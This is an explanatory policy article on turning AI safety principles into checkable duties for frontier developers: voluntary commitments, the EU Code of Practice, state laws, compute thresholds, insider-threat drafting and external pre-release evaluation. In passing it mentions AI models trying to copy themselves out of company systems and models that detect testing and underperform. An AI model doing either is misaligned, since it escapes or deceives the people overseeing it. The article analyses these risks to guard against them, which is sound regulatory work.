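# Turning AI principles into company duties: testing before release, security and public trust

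## The duties governments have asked of AI companies

In 2023 governments began asking the companies that build the most capable AI models to let outsiders test a model before its release, guard it against theft, mark the pictures and sound it produces, check it for discrimination, and report what they learn. These requests have stayed fairly stable since. Some took the form of public pledges, and others became laws with fines attached. Most started from a broad aim such as "safety" or "trust". Such an aim is a principle. It does not specify an act, a deadline or a form of proof, so a company cannot tell when it has done enough and an outsider cannot check. A duty is a specific act that a company must perform or has promised to perform. A commitment is a duty that a company accepted publicly without being legally required to.

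The best-known commitments are those the Biden White House obtained from 16 companies, beginning in July 2023. The document is a few pages long and mentions every precaution on the list. Europe, several US states and the US federal government have since adopted laws, codes and executive orders, mostly with more exact wording.

### Four terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Legal texts set different thresholds for what counts, mostly based on training computation, which is counted in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The EU's threshold for its strictest duties is 10²⁵ operations, according to CSET (2025), a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University. New York's is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and includes later fine-tuning in the total, according to the New York State Senate's text of the law. Training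 computation is a convenient measure because a developer knows it before any testing, but it does not show what the model can do. A federal order of June 2026 instead uses a classified benchmark of a model's cyber abilities.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, adjusted during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the filters and monitoring that the developer puts around its own service, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Some companies publish their weights, but the security duties concern weights that a company has not released.

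Red-teaming means looking for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities. A red-teamer might try to get a model to explain how to culture a pathogen, or check whether it can break into a test network. A company can use its own staff, hired specialists, or both.

An external evaluator is a government body or independent organisation that tests a model it did not build. NIST, the US standards agency, has had this role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not include other frontier companies or provide for public disclosure of the testing.

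### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists the companies that signed the commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence product.

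The White House grouped the commitments under three principles. Safety has the first two, security the next two, and trust the remaining four. In plain words, the text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* comes to this:

1. Companies will red-team their models, internally and with outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers such as biological and cyber threats.
2. They will work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
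3. They will protect unreleased model weights through cybersecurity and an insider threat programme, meaning measures against misuse of access by their own staff or contractors.
4. They will give outsiders an incentive, such as a bounty, to find and report flaws.
5. They will give users a way to tell whether audio or visual content came from an AI, through a watermark (a signal in the content itself), provenance metadata (a signed record attached to the file), or both.
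6. They will publish reports on what their significant new models can and cannot do and which uses suit them, including effects on fairness and bias.
7. They will give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. They will develop AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

The eight commitments vary widely in how specific they are. Under the third, a company should limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it, and keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. The fifth requires the watermark or metadata to identify the service or model, but does not cover written text. In the seventh, companies "commit generally" to things like "empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company could claim to have done. The commitments list discrimination as a topic for red-teaming,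 public reports and research, but the signatories did not promise to run a particular test or achieve a particular result.

The document also applied the same eight commitments to companies in quite different businesses. Wang and colleagues point out that some signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise to protect unreleased weights fits them poorly. Commitments that mention particular models cover only future models more powerful than existing ones. The White House reworded this limit between the first and second rounds.

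The announcement did not provide for enforcement, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* noted at the time. Nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did either. The companies had not promised to publish evidence beyond the public reports, so Wang and colleagues had to score all 16 of them on what each chose to disclose.

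The signatories said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. They didn't specify whose regulations would count or who would decide. This ambiguity was harmless in 2023, when the United States had no such regulation, but it matters more now that three states have passed frontier AI laws covering only some of the eight subjects. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues observe, the companies' commitments were separate and nobody revoked them.

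### What came after

The G7 countries published an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Any developer may adopt the code, which Wang and colleagues class as voluntary. It covers nearly the same topics as the White House list: internal and external testing, security for model weights, content marking, public reports and research on societal risks. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including several from outside the United States, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are also voluntary. They reaffirmed the eight White House items in nearly the same words and added one promise, that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit in France. The framework would set out when the company would judge a severe risk intolerable.

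The EU AI Act binds companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU, whether or not they have signed anything. Basic duties on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models, for which the working threshold is 10²³ operations. Above 10²⁵ operations, where the EU presumes "systemic risk", CSET lists four further duties for the provider: to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure digitally and physically.

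That is still rather vague, and the EU Code of Practice of July 2025 was written to add detail. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign and follow the Code get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence as evidence of compliance with the Act, while those that refuse must prove compliance some other way. Meta said it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on this list because the Act deals with it mainly through separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Another article covers the marking of AI-generated content.

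In the United States, the states acted first. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act closely tracks it, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) dates the final version of the New York act to 27 March 2026 and notes that the amendments aligned some key definitions with California's.

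The New York text, an example of this family of laws, requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new one. A "large" frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company uses third parties to assess that risk and how it secures unreleased weights. The New York State Senate's text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a new state office.

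Under that definition, New York's law does not cover a biased hiring tool or an unmarked fake photograph. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts it with other state AI laws, most of which concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception. The duty on outside testing is also weaker than it first looks, because the law requires no minimum amount of it. A large developer must describe in detail how it handles the use of third parties, and summarise how far they took part in assessing each new model.

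Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first of the three state laws to require an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, which is different from testing the model.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 in response to concerns about cybersecurity. It directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary review in which companies give the government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before wider release to trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety in the older, broader sense towards protection from external threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers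 decline to take part.

The table compares the main instruments on the five duties. A dash means the instrument places no such duty on AI companies.

| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Outside testing | Weight security | Marking content | Discrimination | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Voluntary, never withdrawn | External red-teaming | Yes | Audio and visual | Red-teaming, reports and research; no set test | Public reports |
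| G7 code, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mainly research | Public reports |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | External red-teaming | Yes | Audio and visual | Research on societal risks | Public reports and a safety framework |
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Act binding, partly in application; Code voluntary | In the Code, with exceptions | Yes, for systemic-risk models | Yes, in a separate article | High-risk systems, from December 2027 | To regulators; limited publication |
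| California SB 53 | Binding, in force | Must describe use of third parties | Must describe practices | — | — | Public reports; incidents to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Must describe use of third parties | Must describe practices | — | — | Public reports; incidents to the state |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | In force; voluntary for companies | Government access before release | — | — | — | Voluntary disclosure to agencies |

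Nearly every drafter in the table includes a reporting duty, while the newer American instruments drop the duty on discrimination. The reports go to different readers. California and New York make large developers publish their frameworks, with redactions. Under the EU Code, most of the material goes to the regulator, and CSET criticises the narrow conditions under which a provider must publish even a summary.

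### What is in force, and the attempts to override the states

As of early December 2026, the binding duties on frontier developers among these instruments come from the EU and California. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, delayed a different part of the AI Act, the duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that these duties now start in December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for the other, instead of August 2026. So the EU's main rules against discriminatory AI systems are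 law but do not yet apply.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's laws follow on 1 January 2027. New York has already opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). In Illinois, only the disclosure and whistleblower provisions start in January 2027; the framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three state laws are so similar that they already amount to a de facto national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. That seems right for the large companies, as long as the state laws survive.

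The federal government has spent a year trying to curb state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge these laws and cut states with "onerous" ones off from certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws by implication. The trade publication Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that, at the end of November, none of these measures was a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

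Pressure can change a law even without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had decided the case, the state replaced it with a version based on notices. EPIC complained that the new version removed many of the safety and testing requirements.

Congress could settle the matter, and the leading bill there targets the state frontier laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the core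 of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. The bill would exempt laws of general application, rules for companies that use AI rather than build it, and protections for minors.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the bill is already changing. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Broadband Breakfast raises the difficulty of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

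## Turning a principle into a duty that can be checked

Whether Congress or the states write the rules for frontier developers, they will start from the same broad aims as in 2023. Calling these aims duties does not make them checkable. The July version of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), states that companies "have a duty to build systems that put security first", which is still a principle. The document then narrows it in stages. Putting security first includes guarding models against insider threats, and the third commitment is to invest in safeguards for unreleased weights. Most specifically, companies promise a "robust insider threat detection program" consistent with the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets.

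The narrowing stops there, short of a date, a definition of "robust" or any document that an outsider could ask for.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored the signatories. Two of them judged the same companies independently and disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because of ambiguous wording. They make three recommendations for future commitments:

1. Commitments should be precise, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show completion.
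2. They should be targeted, either at particular companies or at one layer of the AI supply chain, and make clear which companies belong to it.
3. They should enable public verification. For example, each company could report six months after signing what it had done under each commitment. Ideally the report would also show what the company changed because of the pledge, since otherwise it can take credit for things it was doing anyway.

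If duties are written precisely, the public may stop reading them. Wang and colleagues suggest moving the detail into appendices. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, already does this. It has ten short commitments, measures that spell out each one, and appendices that contain much of the technical detail.

### The drafting steps, with one phrase as the example

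To turn a principle into a duty, a drafter must specify who is bound, which models are covered, what the company must do, by when, to what standard, and what evidence will show that it complied. The 2023 phrase on insider threats does not fully specify any of these.

The phrase applies to "companies", including signatories that hold no weights worth stealing. In September 2023 the White House added a sentence recognising that responsibilities vary with a company's role, but it did not assign any. Its separate 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse did. As Wang and colleagues point out, they give Meta and Microsoft different obligations because the two companies run different platforms. For weight security, the natural choice is to assign the duty to whoever holds a copy of the weights. That would exempt companies with nothing to protect and could cover a cloud provider that stores someone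 else's model.

The drafter also has to say who counts as an insider. Samwald and colleagues include senior managers, disgruntled employees, infiltrators and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. They also cover accidental leaks.

The promise applies to unreleased weights of models "in scope", and the two versions of the scope clause, compared below, cover different models.

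A duty should specify the act it requires. A company can "establish" a programme by signing a policy and then never look at an alert, whereas verbs such as "run", "test" and "correct" describe continuing work. The word "detection" is also narrow, because a company could detect a theft and have no means of stopping it. Drafters can test their wording by trying to write the sentence an inspector would use to record a breach. An inspector could record a breach of "establish a robust programme" only if the company had no programme at all.

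**Timing.** The White House announced that the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but set no completion date. Fixed dates are hard to set for models that do not exist yet, so the EU Code ties deadlines to events. A signatory must approve its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. Model weights need protection before release, so the Code's security duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle and end only when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

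"Robust" has no agreed meaning, and the comparison with trade secrets bases the standard on each company's own practice. A company that is careless with its trade secrets may be equally careless with its weights. Samwald and colleagues set the level of protection against outsiders in a better way, by describing the attacker. Companies must plan for a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who have no prior access and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. For insiders, the Code lists types of threat but gives no comparable numbers.

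The principle's wording does not specify what evidence a company must provide. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing everything about how model weights are secured could make them less secure, so the company has to produce two versions of the evidence, a full record for a regulator or independent reviewer and a short statement for everyone else.

Here is one way to rewrite the phrase. The numbers are illustrative, and a real drafter would set them with security specialists.

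> A developer that holds unreleased weights of a covered model must run an insider threat programme that covers every employee, contractor and AI system able to read, copy or change the weights. The programme must be running before training starts and continue until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights. It must prevent any one person from copying the weights without a second person's approval, and must detect any attempt to do so within 24 hours. At least every six months, an independent reviewer must stage an unannounced attempt to copy a decoy file that the developer protects in the same way as the weights. The developer must correct any failure within 30 days. The head of security must sign a record of each test, send it to the regulator within ten business days and keep it for five years. The developer must publish the date and result of each test once it has corrected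 any failure.

An inspector can now record a specific breach, such as "The last test took place eight months ago" or "A contractor copied the decoy and nobody noticed for three days." But passing a staged test does not prove that a patient insider with two accomplices would fail. Paragraph 2 also works only if the developer knows before training whether the model will be covered, which depends on the scope clause.

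### Scope clauses and thresholds

The July 2023 text covers only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Davis Wright Tremaine took this to mean the next generation of models. But the word "current" is ambiguous. If the frontier stays fixed at July 2023, the text now covers almost any serious new model. If the frontier moves as new models are released, the text would never apply to a company that always releases the second-best model.

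The September text compares a model only with the most advanced one "produced by the company". This covers each new flagship, even one far behind the leading models, which makes sense for signatories like Adobe and Salesforce that were not trying to beat GPT-4. But a company "produces" a model by building it, even without releasing it, so a lab with a stronger model in-house could release its second-best without triggering the clause. Neither text defines how to measure "overall more powerful", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that is much better than its predecessor at hacking but worse at most other things.

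Training computation avoids these arguments because a developer knows it in advance. The table applies five scope rules to four invented models. The July clause is taken to refer to the frontier on the day of release, and a model meets the capability test if it is at least as good at hacking as last year's best model.

| Model | July 2023 clause | September 2023 clause | Over 10²⁵ operations (EU) | Over 10²⁶ operations (New York) | Capability test |
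|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest model anyone has built, trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A small company's best model, well behind the leaders, 2 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A large company's efficient second model, which hacks as well as last year's best, 9 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A wasteful training run with a mediocre result, at a company that already has a better model, 2 × 10²⁶ | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

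The case in the top row is close to what has happened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these include models that set new performance records. The count also covers the later stages of training, according to a clarification cited by a forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. So these models stay below the threshold even though New York adds fine-tuning to the total. They are not frontier models under New York's definition, and deploying one doesn't require a transparency report. A large company that has trained some other model above the threshold still owes a safety framework, because that duty applies to the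 company.

Kaplan attributes the low figures to algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes how better algorithms, data and training techniques let developers reach the same capabilities with less computation. If a capability takes *C* operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the same capability will take *C*/*g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. If *C* is 10²⁶ and efficiency triples annually, the requirement falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, and drops below the EU's threshold about a month later. With sixfold annual gains, it would drop below the threshold after about fifteen months. The threshold would still cover inefficient training runs like the one in the bottom row.

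In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on a different number, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He meant these as limits on development, but a drafter could also use loss to define a duty's scope. Loss reflects more efficient pretraining but, as Kaplan notes, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored lower, 137 against 149. The OpenAI figures are rougher, because the two companies measure loss on different data.

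A capability test comes closest to measuring what lawmakers worry about. The US executive order of June 2026 relies on one, with a classified threshold. The EU's legal definition of "high-impact capabilities" also compares a model with the most advanced ones, and computation only creates a presumption that a model meets the definition. Samwald and colleagues also use capability comparisons to release models from duties. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

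Capability tests can come too late, because a company can only test a model once it exists, and by then an insider may already have copied it. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform, which the Code lists as a form of deception. The insider duty should probably depend on both planned computation and test results. Planned computation would trigger the duty before training, and test results would extend it to efficient models that fall below the computation threshold. The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one could stay.

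### Exact rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, which someone applies to the facts afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a requirement to drive carefully is a standard. Likewise, "test every six months" is a rule, and a requirement to be "robust" is a standard.

The case for exact rules is that a company can plan and budget for them, and an inspector with little technical knowledge can check them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make a version of this argument about Pachocki's idea of limiting perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss. They consider such a limit harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case (a reasoned argument that a system is safe) because the limit uses a concrete metric.

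One objection is that companies will aim at the metric. Larsen and colleagues themselves point out that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its ability. Under the insider duty, a developer might guard the decoy file better than the real weights. Letting the reviewer choose when and where to test makes this harder but not impossible. Rules also go out of date, as the computation thresholds have.

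Standards adapt better than exact rules. Someone writing an exact rule on insiders in 2023 might well have listed employees and contractors but left out AI models that copy themselves. A duty to protect against "insider threats" can cover those models without an amendment. Standards are also harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. A company that has a signed security policy but leaves a thousand alerts unread complies with a rule requiring a policy, but it would fail a standard requiring adequate protection.

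But the value of a standard also depends on who applies it, and under the 2023 commitments the companies judged themselves. Meta, for example, counted publishing material about its models as fulfilling its promise to share information with governments and other companies. Wang and colleagues disagreed because they were looking for information beyond what a company makes public. They came to question whether such high-level commitments mean anything.

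The duty can be exact about the actor, the deadline and the evidence, because these hardly change as the technology does. The protective measures are better left partly open, provided that a regulator has the staff and access to judge them. In the draft above, paragraph 3 is the most likely to become outdated. A drafter could replace it with "appropriate protection against insiders" and keep the rest, if "appropriate" had a usable definition.

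### The EU Code's drafting devices

In the Code, Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A company can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or an even more innovative approach. "Best practice" is what providers of the most capable models accept as working best at the time, and "state of the art" is the forefront of research and technology that goes beyond best practice.

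The definition sets no fixed level, and if it required only best practice, the industry could set its own standard. According to the Code's recitals, however, appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that relies on a particular practice must also keep a record of its reasons for choosing it and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. This makes the company responsible for explaining its choice and gives the regulator something to examine.

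Another device is a list of steps that count as compliance, which lawyers call a safe harbour. The Code requires companies to define clearly who is responsible for systemic risk. The measure is "presumed to be fulfilled" if the company does four things:

- a board committee or independent body oversees risk management;
- the executives who run research and products own the risks that their work creates;
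- at least one other executive, with no responsibility for that work, monitors how the company manages them;
- someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance, with support from an audit function.

A company may organise itself differently, but must then show that its own arrangement is clear. An inspector can check most of the list against an organisation chart, but not whether the monitoring executive can stop a release. The safe harbour also still relies on an open standard, because the company must follow the steps "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models. The presumption covers only this measure, and even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

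For security, the Code pairs each objective with a default method. One objective is to stop people from taking a job to steal weights, and the default is background checks. A company may use another method that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office. The insider duty could use the same structure, with the second person's approval in paragraph 3 as the default.

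Key performance indicators (KPIs) are set measures of how well an organisation is doing, such as the share of staged thefts that it detects. They would have made checking easier, but the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained none and told readers not to expect any in the final version. The drafters had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Their drafting principles suggest this was because measures should be specific enough for providers to know how to meet them, but should avoid unnecessary proxy metrics, which companies can satisfy without achieving the measure's purpose. The drafters also wanted a Code that could be updated quickly, for instance by referring to incident databases and consensus standards that change over time.

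The final text still contains many numerical requirements. Companies must encrypt stored weights to at least 256-bit security as appropriate, review who has access to them at least every six months, and give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These numbers specify what a company must do and hand over, but they do not measure how well the protection works, so the AI Office has to judge that from each company's own account.

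## Arranging outside testing before a model is released

A regulator that has only a company's own account of a model learns about the problems the company looked for, but an external evaluator may look for others. The EU Code explains how to arrange an outside test in more detail than any of the American instruments. An appendix to the Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires a company to have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The company must complete the full assessment before it puts the model on the market.

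The Code excuses a company from outside testing in two cases. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which must either have been on the market before the Code or have passed a full assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, and the company must know of no change that would materially raise the risk. In practice this exempts minor updates. But the company makes the comparison itself, and if both models score close to the maximum, the benchmark can't show an improvement.

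The other case is a company that searched early for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. An inspector can easily check the call's dates, but its terms matter more, because a call that offers three days with the public version of a chatbot would probably attract no serious evaluator.

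### Choosing the risks to test

The Code has companies write scenarios for each risk before they test anything. "Biological risk" is too broad to test, but an evaluator can work with a scenario in which someone with a biology degree and no laboratory experience tries to culture a particular pathogen. For misuse, the quantity to measure is often uplift, meaning how much more people achieve with the model than without it. That requires a comparison group, for instance people who attempt the same task with only a search engine. Methods for this are still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft on the subject for public comment on 24 November. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

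A request to "test for cyber risk" is also ambiguous, because an evaluator could do any of these:

- measure capability, which is what the model can do with its safeguards switched off;
- test the safeguards, by trying to get the release version to help with an attack;
- test propensity, which is whether the model breaks into systems when nobody has asked it to.

The testing agreement should specify which of these the company wants, since they require different versions of the model and different skills. A good result on one does not imply a good result on the others. For example, a model that refuses every request for help with hacking may still be very good at hacking.

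### Choosing the evaluator

The Code requires external evaluators to have expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and suitable information security, and to agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. It suggests that members of a testing team have a PhD or equivalent experience, have written a widely used test, or have worked in the field for three years.

An outside evaluator's independence is harder to establish than its competence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators they select, and proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. Some companies also pay their evaluators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reported in its late-2025 AI Safety Index that Google DeepMind pays its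 outside testers for their time. Payment alone does not discredit a test, since companies also pay their financial auditors, but an evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to go easy on the client. A contract can reduce this problem by fixing the fee in advance and barring the company from ending the test early because of its findings.

Government bodies don't depend on the company's fees. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023. It tests the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse, and leading labs voluntarily give it access before release. Stan's (2026) *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* relayed a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested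 them. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy covered every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure US systems first. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, without giving it to the institute.

The administration soon reversed its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Still, the episode showed that under voluntary access, a company could lose its best-qualified outside tester within weeks, for reasons unrelated to the model or the quality of the testing.

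The American counterpart, the NIST unit that signed the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November, describes a weak institution. CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely particular systems performed.

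According to two anonymous former officials cited in the same story, CAISSI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right. CAISSI still publishes guidance on methods, such as November's draft on uplift, but that guidance doesn't show how a particular model performed. For a company that wants its test results to persuade outsiders, CAISSI's technical skill may matter less than whether it can publish an unwelcome finding.

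### Agreeing access, time and secrecy

What an evaluator can find depends heavily on how much of the model it can reach. The Code requires "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes:

- the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input);
- its gradients (how its output would change if someone adjusted its weights or input);
- its raw output scores, from which it picks each next word;
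- its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering);
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that a developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.

The words "where appropriate" give a company a lot of discretion. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make the term more concrete. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access exposes all of them and permits fine-tuning. Each level also includes a corresponding amount of information about the model. The table's examples of what evaluators can find come from this paper and from *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025).

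| Level | Access and information | What an evaluator can find | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box; minimal information | Dangerous abilities, ways round the safeguards and unsafe behaviour that appear in the output | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box; substantial information | More precise estimates of ability, leaks of training data, some hidden triggers | A significant jump in capability |
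| AL3 | White-box; comprehensive information | Abilities that emerge after fine-tuning, and the internal causes of a behaviour | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

A black-box evaluator with a helpful-only model can give it real hacking tasks and see whether it completes them. If it does poorly, its chain of thought can help show whether it was unable to do them or refused. Tlaie and Farrell therefore understate what black-box testing can do when they compare it to doing biology without a microscope and describe it as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe.

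Deeper access does save a lot of work, though. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 300 times in a row. The evaluator can't tell from the outputs alone whether the probability of a harmful answer was one in a thousand or one in a billion. With access to the model's output probabilities, the evaluator can often estimate this directly. Fine-tuning access also matters, because someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model, and an evaluator who never tries this won't know what the resulting model could do.

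Charnock and colleagues match their levels to the Code's definition of "appropriate": AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. If they are right, AL2 should often be the minimum, because the Code's recitals expect appropriate measures to meet at least the state of the art in many cases. They wrote in January 2026 and expected the standards to change.

The Code calls separately for information, which is easier for a company to give than access to the model's internals. Depending on the risk and the method, this information includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results. An evaluator who sees the company's own tests can look for gaps in them instead of repeating them.

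Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for designing, debugging, running and analysing tests for most risks and methods. The Code also requires enough computing power for long runs and repeats. Many evaluators have had much less time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to build new ones.

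Confidentiality has to protect both sides. Someone with access to a model's output probabilities can work out trade secrets such as its size, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan an actual attack. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators access to both through a controlled interface that doesn't expose the weights, along with temporary accounts, audit logs and non-disclosure agreements. They think companies can probably manage the risks this way, as other industries do.

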